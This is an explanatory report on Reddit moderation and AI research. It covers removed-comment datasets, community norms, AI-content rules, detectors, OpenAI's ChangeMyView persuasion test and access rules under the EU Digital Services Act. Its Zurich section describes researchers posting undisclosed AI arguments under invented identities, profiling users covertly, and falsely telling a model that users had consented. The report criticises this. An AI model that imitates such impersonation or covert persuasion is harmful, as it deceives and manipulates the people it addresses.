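Once a moderator removes a comment, other users can no longer read it, so researchers had to copy it beforehand. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues did this from May 2016 to March 2017. Their program used the API to record comments from across Reddit as people posted them, then requested each one again by its identifier a day later. If a moderator had removed the comment, Reddit returned "removed" instead of the text, and the program looked up the original in its log. Comments that users had deleted themselves came back as "deleted", so the team could leave those out.

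The one-day wait was a compromise. Moderators deal with most violations within 24 hours, but any comment they removed later went into the data as acceptable. AutoModerator, a bot that many subreddits use to filter comments, may also have removed some comments before the program could copy them.

Researchers could later use Pushshift instead of running their own collector. *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation* (2024) used it every day from August to October 2022 to copy new posts from ten fashion and ten gaming subreddits. When the researchers checked the posts through Reddit's API two months later, moderators had removed 35% of the content in the fashion subreddits and 13% in the gaming ones.

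### What 2.8 million removals showed

Chandrasekharan's team collected 4.6 million removed comments. They discarded about a million that were replies to other removed comments, because moderators often remove a comment's replies along with it. They then kept only English-language subreddits with at least 5,000 removals, which left 2,831,664 comments from 100 subreddits.

For each of the 100 subreddits, the team trained a classifier on that subreddit's removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran every classifier on every removed comment to predict which subreddits' moderators would have removed it. A comment removed from r/nba, for example, also got a prediction for r/AskHistorians.

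The team looked for norms at three scales. To find norms shared by nearly all the subreddits, it used comments that at least 96 classifiers would remove. It also grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, which produced six groups and left four subreddits ungrouped. At each scale, software sorted the comments into topics, and three researchers read examples and tried to name the norm behind each topic.

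| Scale | Norms found | Examples of what moderators removed |
|---|---|---|
| Macro (nearly all subreddits) | 8 | Racist and homophobic slurs, personal attacks, abuse of moderators |
| Meso (a group of subreddits) | 21 | Jokes, personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks |
| Micro (one subreddit) | 15 | School-level science theories on r/askscience, arguing with the author on r/creepyPMs |

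A survey would probably have missed the norm against saying thanks, since few people would call it a violation to thank someone. Moderators may remove thank-you comments because they add nothing for other readers of the thread.

The classifiers were only moderately accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.714, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. Random errors are unlikely to make 96 classifiers agree, but all of them could make the same mistake, such as treating any swear word as a violation. The macro norms are still believable, because one would expect most moderators to remove slurs and personal attacks.

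Some of the meso norms are harder to believe. The largest group, 43 subreddits including r/socialism and r/aww, which is for cute animals, supposedly has a norm against "excessive hedging". Moderators of r/aww probably don't object to people sounding tentative, so the classifiers may instead have picked up phrases that are common in arguments moderators shut down. The researchers also couldn't name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined, partly because they did not have the surrounding conversations.

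Even perfect predictions of which comments get removed would show only what moderators enforce, and other members may disagree with the moderators. Researchers also can't use removals to study norms that nobody breaks.

Other researchers built on this work. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) added the missing conversations and recorded which type of rule each comment broke. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) released more than 40,000 removed comments labelled by macro norm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used the macro norms to estimate how many violations moderators miss in 97 of the subreddits, though it did not count comments that broke only a local rule.

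### Written rules

Casey Fiesler and colleagues sorted the rules that subreddits publish into 24 types. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) reports that Fiesler's team found that size was the main predictor of whether a subreddit had rules, and that the rules depended on the topic. Art communities, for example, had more rules about copyright.

Written rules are easier to collect than removed comments because they stay public, but they are an incomplete guide to norms. Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that about half of subreddits had no written rules, and most of the norms they found were not in any written rules. Moderators of r/AskReddit, for instance, removed comments that cited Wikipedia, although no written rule forbade it. Moderators may also stop enforcing a rule without taking it down. Researchers therefore learn most by comparing the rules with the removed comments.

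### What closure does to each step

When Pushshift closed to researchers in 2023, they lost the easiest way to copy comments before moderators removed them. Researchers with API access could still run their own collectors, but they will lose that option too in March 2027.

| Step | What it requires | After March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy comments as people post them | A live feed from the API | Needs an agreement with Reddit |
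| Check later which ones have gone | An API request for each comment | Needs an agreement with Reddit |
| Train and compare classifiers | Removed and surviving comments | Possible with older data |
| Compare removals with written rules | The rules in force at the time | Possible where someone saved them |

A laboratory with its own copy of Reddit comments from early 2027 will not know which ones moderators removed unless it checks them before the API closes.

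Some archives have kept growing. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) used posts and comments from as late as November 2025, taken from Arctic Shift, a successor to Pushshift. An archive like this helps researchers study removed comments only if it copied them before moderators took them down.

Moderators will still be able to see what they remove in their own subreddits, so researchers could ask them for help. This might work for a study of five communities, but a study of 100 would need 100 volunteer teams to agree, and teams that expected criticism would be the most likely to refuse. Reddit could supply removed comments through its programme for researchers, but it would then decide who may examine moderation on its own site.

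Researchers can still study many questions about past moderation using old archives. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) used 9.8 million archived comments from three subreddits, including r/Braincels and r/TheRedPill, which Reddit had banned or quarantined (a quarantine makes a subreddit harder to find). It examined whether their users then joined r/exredpill, where people leaving these movements support one another.

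*The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset on 25 bans, quarantines and sets of removals from 2015 to 2023. It contains nearly 39 million messages by 339,125 users, from the three months before and after each event. Researchers can use it to compare events on the same terms, which is hard when each team collects its own data. But most of the events came from earlier studies, so the dataset favours famous cases. Cerulli and colleagues point out that an EU database of more recent moderation decisions by large platforms leaves out the text that moderators acted on.

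Old archives can also mislead researchers about the history of moderation. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) found almost no removed comments in its Pushshift data before 2015, an average of 197 per subreddit in 2015, and more than 600 a year after that. The total number of comments did not jump in the same way. The study attributes the increase to AutoModerator and better tools, which is plausible. But Pushshift started collecting data in 2015, so a change in how the archive captured removals could explain part of the increase.

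### Whether researchers should keep removed text

A person whose comment disappears from Reddit may reasonably expect it to be gone, but an archive can preserve an insult or a confession for years alongside a username. The objection to archiving is strongest when people delete their own comments, because they have made their wishes clear. When a moderator removes a comment, the author's wishes are less clear, since the author may have wanted it to stay up or may be glad it is gone.

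Chandrasekharan and colleagues discussed the problem with their university's ethics board and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. They did not use comments that their authors had deleted, and they did not link removed comments to the people who wrote them. They collected their data through Reddit's official API.

These precautions did not fully protect commenters. The program checked each comment after a day, so one that its author deleted a week later would still be in the data. The paper also quotes removed comments word for word, so anyone with the Pushshift files could search for one and probably find the username. Cerulli and colleagues replaced usernames with codes, but their dataset has the same weakness because it includes the messages.

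The best reason to keep removed comments is that moderators have power over other people's speech. Outsiders can't check whether moderators treated two groups differently for saying the same thing unless they can read the removed comments. This would justify keeping the text for approved researchers, but not publishing it for anyone to download.

Researchers could instead keep only their measurements. Ibrahim and Zaki never requested usernames and discarded the text of each post after scoring it. This protects users well, and it suited a study that needed only averages. But a team studying norms often has to reread the comments when someone questions its categories, as with the supposed norm against hedging. A reasonable compromise would be to store moderator-removed text under supervision, delete text that users delete, and paraphrase any published examples. But researchers would have to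 check Reddit again to honour later deletions, and the closure of the API will make that harder.

### Rules about AI-generated content

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, communities have had to decide whether members may post text and images made with AI. Lloyd and two colleagues interviewed Reddit moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023). The moderators worried about lower quality, inaccurate information and strained relationships between members. But some judged AI by how people used it. A moderator of r/AskHistorians saw no problem with an expert writing an answer in German and translating it with ChatGPT, because the ideas were still the expert's own.

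Lloyd and colleagues collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. They refined a language model's instructions until its results closely matched those of human coders, then used it to identify rules about AI. Among the 227,737 English-language subreddits present both times, the number with AI rules rose from 1,348 to 2,808. That was only 1.2% of them, but among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. The number of subreddits with any rules grew by only 8.1%, so a general increase in rule-writing doesn't explain the change.

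About 55% of the AI rules were outright bans. Another 24% were partial bans, and 18% were requests to disclose the use of AI. Nearly half of the rules concerned images. The most common reasons given were quality and authenticity. AI rules were most common in communities about art or celebrities and less common in those offering social support.

These counts probably understate opposition to AI, because moderators can remove AI-written text under an older rule against spam or low-effort posts. Researchers would need removed comments from after 2022 to find out how often this happens.

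Some communities have the opposite norm. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) found that r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated work, and that r/aiArt forbids members from questioning whether someone made an image with AI. A model trained on the average Reddit rule would give bad advice in either community.

Following a community's rules may not be enough to make AI-written text acceptable. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) examined AI-generated replies for subreddits about recovery from opioid misuse. It warns moderators that replies that follow the community's norms superficially and inappropriately could put people seeking help at risk.

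Bans on AI content also depend on people recognising it. Members of r/RealOrAI vote on whether images and other media are genuine. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found that their odds of mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. If moderators elsewhere are becoming similarly suspicious, they will remove more human work, and researchers will not be able to treat everything removed as "AI" as a reliable sample of AI content.

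Lloyd and colleagues published their data, so anyone can study the rules as they stood in 2024. Updating the data will be harder, because the team could read the rules from ordinary web pages in 2023, but by 2024 Reddit's tighter limits had led them to use the API.

### How much of Reddit is AI-written

In *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli searched for AI-written comments in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model. To avoid false alarms, they set a strict cut-off and ignored comments shorter than about 200 words, which excluded three-quarters of the comments. The monthly share of AI text peaked at about 8.5% on r/teenagers and never exceeded 1.3% on r/politics. Subreddits about suicide and mental health had very little AI text, which may be one reason so few support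 communities have AI rules.

Two companies that sell AI detectors have published newer estimates, based on posts that users of their browser extensions saw. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) covers about a million posts that Pangram scanned from April 2026. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) gives results from GPTZero's scans, including figures for July to October.

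| Study | What it measured on Reddit | Result | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and colleagues | Long comments, 2022–24 | Monthly peaks of up to 9% | Strict cut-off, so probably an undercount |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Extra growth in AI posts in advice communities compared with hobby ones, 2021–22 to 2024–25 | 2 to 3 percentage points | Ranks an AI post above a human one 88–97% of the time |
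| Spero | Posts and replies over 50 words, 2026 | 4.4% overall, 11.6% of posts | Company claims 0.01% false positives |
| Cui | Posts seen by users, July–October 2026 | About 5% | Company claims under 0.002% false positives on essay-length text |

Other sites have much more AI text than Reddit. Cui put the share at 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook and 13% on X. On the wider web, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated that about one in four pages available to crawlers had AI-generated text in August 2026. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Reddit's relatively small share of AI text is probably part of why AI companies value the site.

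The companies' samples depend on what people worried about AI happen to read, so they are not random. Both give a figure of about 5%, which is reassuring, but they could be biased in the same direction.

Independent tests suggest that the detectors are accurate, though the tests have limits. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. It was the only one of four detectors that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, including Reddit posts, and neither labeled any of them as AI. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still flag none of 200 about one time in 20. The texts also came from a public benchmark, so the companies could have trained their detectors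 on them.

Small error rates matter most where AI text is rare. According to Spero, 98.1% of Reddit replies were human, so Pangram flagged about 190 in every 10,000 as at least partly AI-written. About one of these would be a false alarm at Pangram's claimed error rate, compared with about 150 at an error rate of 1.5%.

Replies are also harder to judge than posts. Ibrahim and Zaki found that the detector Fast-DetectGPT could barely distinguish human comments from those written by three of the four models they tried. Another detector, Binoculars, did better but still struggled with two of them. The low figure for replies therefore depends heavily on Pangram working as well on Reddit comments as its maker claims.

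If the figures are right, AI affects the stories people post for judgement more than the judgements they receive. AI-written disputes are therefore a greater concern than AI-written replies for a researcher collecting new disputes from r/AmItheAsshole.

### A human baseline from before ChatGPT

Archives from before 2023 let researchers measure a detector's false positives directly, because a detector that labels a post from 2021 as AI-written is almost always wrong. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran this test on old application essays. GPTZero and Pangram rarely flagged them, but GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident results and counted "mixed" text as AI. Old Reddit posts would allow a similar test on slang and short, casual writing, which GPTZero's figure for essay-length texts does not cover.

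A baseline can also show whether a detector is unfair to particular writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an older detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the other posts. The difference might be due to bias, or one group might have used AI more often. Using only posts from before 2020 would reduce this uncertainty, according to the study.

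Old posts are an imperfect baseline. A few people were already using language models before ChatGPT, and detector companies may have trained on the same archives, which would make their products look more accurate than they are. Ordinary writing on Reddit also changes. Ibrahim and Zaki found that posts in every group of communities looked slightly less machine-like in 2024–25 than in 2021–22, even though AI use had presumably grown. They still detected a relative increase in advice communities by comparing them with hobby communities over the same period.

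Norms change too, so an archive that works as a baseline for human writing can be badly out of date about what people accept. The largest share of the removed comments from 2016 and 2017 came from r/The_Donald, which Reddit has since banned. One of the eight macro norms concerned arguments about Donald Trump. Those comments can't show how moderators now treat someone they suspect of using ChatGPT, or whether other members think the moderators are right.

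## Tests of persuasion built from r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. When a reply succeeds, the poster says so publicly, and for a decade researchers have used these acknowledgements to study persuasion. OpenAI built a test of its models from the subreddit's old posts. A team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments there.

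### What a delta records

Posters have to explain their view in at least 500 characters and accept that they may be wrong. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they answer it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explain what changed. A bot confirms each delta and counts how many each user has earned.

Researchers have used deltas to measure persuasion since *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), whose dataset covers about 20,600 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. Several people usually try to change the same poster's mind, so researchers can compare a reply that earned a delta with a similar one that did not. In one discussion, the poster argued that careful drivers should be free to choose their own speed. Two replies raised much the same objections in similar words, but only one earned a delta.

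Tan and colleagues found that in busy discussions, the first two people to reply were three times as likely to change the poster's mind as the tenth. After five rounds of argument with the poster, a challenger had almost no chance of succeeding. Successful replies also tended to use different words from the original post. The team did not claim that any of these patterns caused people to change their minds.

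A delta is a poor measure of how far someone's view has moved. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their view from those who revise it and those who merely concede a good point, though all three may award a delta. A delta also doesn't show whether the change lasted. A missing delta doesn't necessarily mean the poster was unpersuaded, since they may have lost interest or forgotten to give one.

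*Change My View?* and *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, still use the discussions that Tan's team collected. These predate ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote the replies. But the subreddit has since grown from about 211,000 subscribers to around four million, and what persuaded its early members may not persuade the current ones.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI described its ChangeMyView evaluation in the *o1 System Card* (2024), a report on the abilities and risks of its o1 model. OpenAI collected posts from the subreddit along with persuasive human replies, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then read each post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these grades.

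The resulting score is the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o and the o1 models scored about 80–90%, which OpenAI described as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. It used "clear superhuman performance" only for scores above 95%. According to an Ars Technica article quoted in *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users*, GPT-3.5 had reached the 38th percentile.

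The percentile compares the ratings of AI and human replies, and doesn't measure how many minds the models changed. Suppose every AI reply gets a 3, while 85% of the human replies get a 2 and the rest get a 4. The AI would score 85%, even if none of the evaluators changed their opinion. The evaluators were judging arguments addressed to the original posters, who never saw the AI replies.

The score also depends on which human replies are used for comparison. OpenAI calls them "persuasive" but doesn't explain how it selected them. Beating 85% of them would be impressive if they had all earned deltas, but much less so if they included ordinary replies, most of which don't earn one.

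Contamination could help a model differently here than in a test of moral verdicts, because a model trained on the original discussion could reuse the argument that won the delta. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, from February 2025, states whether several of its biology tests were contaminated, but not whether the ChangeMyView test was. The card also does not specify whether the model, which can search the web, could look up the original threads during the test.

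OpenAI told TechCrunch that the evaluation was unrelated to its licence for Reddit's data. TechCrunch's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion* reported that the company had no plans to release the evaluation. TechCrunch could not establish how OpenAI had obtained the posts. The subreddit's moderators later said the source was a downloaded copy of the subreddit's data.

OpenAI has probably stopped using the test to decide whether a model is safe to release. It reported results in the 80th to 90th percentile again for o3-mini in January 2025 and for deep research in February. In the February system card, OpenAI also said it was reconsidering its approach because real influence campaigns often depend on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, not only on well-written arguments. In April, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the company's process for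 assessing severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before release and rely on its terms of use and on monitoring for misuse. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the company's newer models under that framework for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement.

OpenAI's criticism of its own test was sound, but dropping the test before finding a better one leaves outsiders with less evidence of how persuasive its models are. Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly, because OpenAI has not published the posts, the replies or the full grading rubric. They could build a similar one from the 2013–2015 discussions, but every current model may have been trained on them. After the API closes in March 2027, a test using new posts would need Reddit's agreement.

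An outside team could avoid Reddit by paying people to write new material, as with tests of moral judgement. The team would not need deltas, because it could use evaluators' grades as the outcome, as OpenAI did. But it would need a good set of human replies for comparison, and paid writers may try less hard than people who enjoy arguing on r/ChangeMyView.

### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich team used AI to reply to 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView without telling anyone that AI had written the replies. The team described the method in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

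A program first excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models received only the post.
- In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models used this profile to write the reply.
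- In the community-aligned condition, a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after training on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the program generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content. An account posing as an ordinary user then posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

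| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Other users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The comparison with other users makes the AI look more persuasive, because some of their replies were hasty or half-hearted. The team therefore also compared its results with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies did better than about 99% of these users, and better than 98% of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. Tan and colleagues found that early replies have an advantage on the subreddit, but the Zurich team reported that its results held after it adjusted for timing.

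Personalisation made little difference, about one percentage point. With roughly 160 posts in each condition, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could not have reliably detected even a five-point effect. The team had profiled people without their knowledge to test personalisation, but it had too few posts to measure the effect precisely.

The team excluded more than half of the posts because they disappeared after it had replied, which left 478. If people annoyed by a reply were more likely to delete their posts, this would have made the AI look more persuasive than it was. The deletions may have had nothing to do with the replies, but the abstract doesn't compare the posts that disappeared with those that stayed.

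Particle.news' *University of Zurich Halts AI Study After Reddit Experiment Sparks Legal Action* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, which works out to a success rate of 7.7%. This isn't comparable with the rates in the table because the accounts often commented more than once in a discussion, and the totals probably include posts that the team left out.

The results also don't show how much of the persuasion came from the arguments and how much from lies about who was making them. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A poster who gave a delta to the supposed counsellor may have been responding to the claimed experience. A better design would have tested the same arguments with and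 without the invented identity, though the deception would have been no more acceptable.

According to the abstract, users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-written. But Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, which hid their posts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media article.

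### How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers. They complained to the university, asked it to block publication, and told the community about the experiment on 26 April 2025. They said the accounts had broken the subreddit's rules against undisclosed AI and Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the team.

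The university at first defended publication. In a reply that the moderators quoted, it said the project had produced important insights, the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also said the lead researcher had received a formal warning. After the public reaction, the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish.

According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study, but 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging". Its non-binding advice to the researchers was to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The committee now plans to review such studies more strictly and consult the communities beforehand.

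The researchers also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Nobody outside the team can therefore check the abstract's figures. Reddit removed the AI-written comments, but an archive may have copied them first. Anyone studying deltas from those months will count the bots' arguments as human ones unless they exclude the accounts the moderators listed.

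### Whether the researchers needed consent

The researchers apologised for breaking the ban on AI comments but argued that the subject's importance justified it. They said that people on the subreddit had asked for arguments against their own views, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They also said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. BGR reports that they called the study low-risk and said it could help online communities.

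The researchers' best argument is that someone with worse intentions could run the same bots and never disclose it. Communities would benefit from knowing how well such bots work, and the abstract makes a reasonable case that experiments with paid participants can't fully show this, because the participants know researchers are watching them.

Posters had asked for arguments from other people, under rules that banned undisclosed AI. They hadn't agreed to let researchers use a model to guess their ethnicity and politics from their old comments. In their instructions to that model, the researchers falsely stated that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Casey Fiesler, whose team had catalogued subreddits' rules, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

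Sara Gilbert of Cornell University raised a different objection, that members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people. This would also harm members who never received an AI reply, so even consent from every poster would not have fully addressed the problem. The community would have needed a say too, most practically through its moderators.

The researchers might have been able to run an experiment on the subreddit with users' consent. If the moderators agreed, the team could have asked for volunteers willing to receive some AI replies over the next few months, without telling them which replies were AI-written. The volunteers might have been more suspicious than usual, and they may have differed from other users. The results would have been less realistic, but the team could probably have published them. The moderators had already helped more than a dozen research teams,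 though they might have refused this one.

Studies that only read public posts raise a milder version of the problem. Few of them go through ethical review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study that found only 13.9% of the Reddit research it examined mentioned an ethics board or something similar. The moderators distinguished between observing members and manipulating them. That distinction seems right, and it explains why they accepted OpenAI's test, which used old posts, but not the Zurich team's.

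### Whether the experiment changed Reddit's access policy

There is little evidence that the experiment influenced Reddit's decision to restrict its data. Reddit was charging for its data before the experiment began. It started requiring approval for all API use about six months after the scandal, so a connection is possible, but the main reasons it has given publicly are scraping and commercial use. In its response to the experiment, Reddit promised better detection of inauthentic accounts.

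Closing the API would also be a poor way to prevent another experiment like this one. It might make it harder to profile people in bulk, but a researcher could still copy a post into a chatbot and paste the answer into Reddit by hand. Careful researchers who ask permission to read old discussions would lose more than someone already willing to break the rules.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which had surveyed researchers about the closure of Twitter's API, condemned the Zurich experiment in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). It warned that companies often use ethical failures, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, as an excuse to restrict research. Reddit does not appear to have used the experiment this way so far, but it could still do so when deciding whom to admit to its programme for researchers.

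### Experiments with recruited participants

Researchers can also measure persuasion by paying people to talk to a chatbot. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in Science, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. According to Petrova's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (2025), this study and a related one showed that the models persuaded people mainly with large amounts of information, some of it false, and not by tailoring arguments to the individual. The small effect of personalisation in the Zurich study is consistent with that finding, but the estimate is too imprecise to add much support.

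A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled humans. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

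Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control chat did. The AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, from participants who chose how much of a £1 bonus to give.

All participants had consented, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. This weakens the Zurich team's claim that its study required secrecy, because researchers can hide which replies are AI-written without hiding the experiment, at least when they recruit the participants themselves.

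| | OpenAI's test | Zurich experiment | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the argument | Evaluators reading someone else's discussion | The person who posted the opinion | The person in the conversation |
| Measure | Grade from 1 to 5 | Whether the reply earned a delta | Change in agreement on a 100-point scale |
| Human comparison | Replies from the subreddit | Other users' replies | Laypeople, debaters and fundraisers |
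| Missing results | Not reported | 55% of posts | 4–5% of matched participants in the opinion studies |
| Later follow-up | None reported | None reported | After 5 to 10 months |

The greatest advantage of recruiting participants is that researchers can follow up with them. Among those who answered again months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A poster who awards a delta may likewise return to the old opinion within a month. The Zurich team could not have checked for this without contacting people who didn't know they were in an experiment.

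With recruited participants, researchers can also find out why an argument worked. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages, and the AI was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

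The AI's lead over a good human writer may be smaller on r/ChangeMyView than in this experiment's live chats. A chat ended if either side was inactive for four minutes, and nobody could paste in text. A person on the forum can spend an hour on a reply, look up sources and paste in notes. The lead still appears large in the Zurich figures, but the accounts in that study could also invent personal experiences.

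A live community is better for studying what happens when people argue about opinions they chose to post, with several others competing to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the topics, and their participants gave one stranger their attention for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do unpaid. But r/ChangeMyView isn't representative of ordinary political argument either. Its members come to have their views challenged, so an argument that works there may fail with someone who would rather not discuss the subject.

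Researchers can still run experiments with recruited participants after the closure of Reddit's API, but outsiders may be unable to read the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts and withheld the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work. Such transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could use them to train more persuasive models. The training risk may be smaller than it sounds, because the Zurich team trained a model on comments that had earned deltas, and it did worse than the ordinary models.

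A university could collect its own conversations. At the study's rate of £12 an hour for participants, 1,000 sessions of 20 minutes would cost about £4,000, plus recruitment fees and the cost of running the models. Hiring skilled humans for comparison would cost much more, since the fundraisers alone earned £140 an hour.

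## Access rights under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA obliges the largest platforms to give researchers data for studying certain risks to society. The European Commission has fined X partly for obstructing researchers, and a Berlin court has ordered X to give data to a non-profit organisation. The DSA also lets researchers request data that platforms keep private, but by mid-September 2026 nobody was known to have obtained any that way.

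### The two routes

Article 40 applies only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission had designated about 25 before August 2026, when it added Reddit, ChatGPT and the gaming platform Roblox.

Researchers who want publicly accessible data, such as posts that any user can read, apply to the platform under Article 40(12). For non-public data, such as records of the posts a platform has removed, they apply under Article 40(4) to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the DSA. If the coordinator approves, the applicant becomes a vetted researcher, but only for the project and the data in the application.

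The table draws mainly on the *FAQs* (2025) from the Commission's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and on *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The platform | The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
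| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits | Researchers who are also affiliated with a research organisation |
| Permitted purpose | Research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, or assessing what platforms do to reduce those risks |
| Other conditions | Disclose funding, protect the data, request only what the project needs | The same, and publish the results free of charge |
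| Deadline | "Without undue delay", with real-time data where technically possible | 80 working days, which the coordinator can extend |
| Grounds for refusal | The applicant does not meet the conditions | The same, though the platform can also object to an approved request |

The DSA uses EU copyright law's definition of a research organisation, which covers universities and other non-profit bodies whose main purpose is research. A campaign group that does some research might not qualify, but it can still apply for access to public data.

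The purpose limit is a greater obstacle for research on everyday norms. The DSA's systemic risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. A study of how Facebook groups treat members who question vaccines would easily fit within these risks, but researchers studying how commenters judge a guest who left a wedding early would need to show a convincing link to one of them.

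### One application for non-public data

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied for non-public data from TikTok as soon as they could, as part of a team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*). The team wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and political live streams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage.

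The team asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably return. It also wanted data that no API offers, including reported content, records of videos reshared outside TikTok, and the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

The procedure comes from a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025 and that took effect on 29 October. Goanta and Iamnitchi say they applied on 28 October, the day the online portal opened. They chose the Dutch coordinator, which gave a non-binding initial opinion and passed the application to Ireland, where TikTok has its EU base. The decision fell under Irish law.

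On 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, the Irish coordinator refused the application because the team had failed five of the seven criteria. The team had not proved its members' status as researchers, their independence from commercial interests or their ability to keep the data secure. It had also not sufficiently justified the data and time periods it wanted, or explained what it could publish without exposing personal data.

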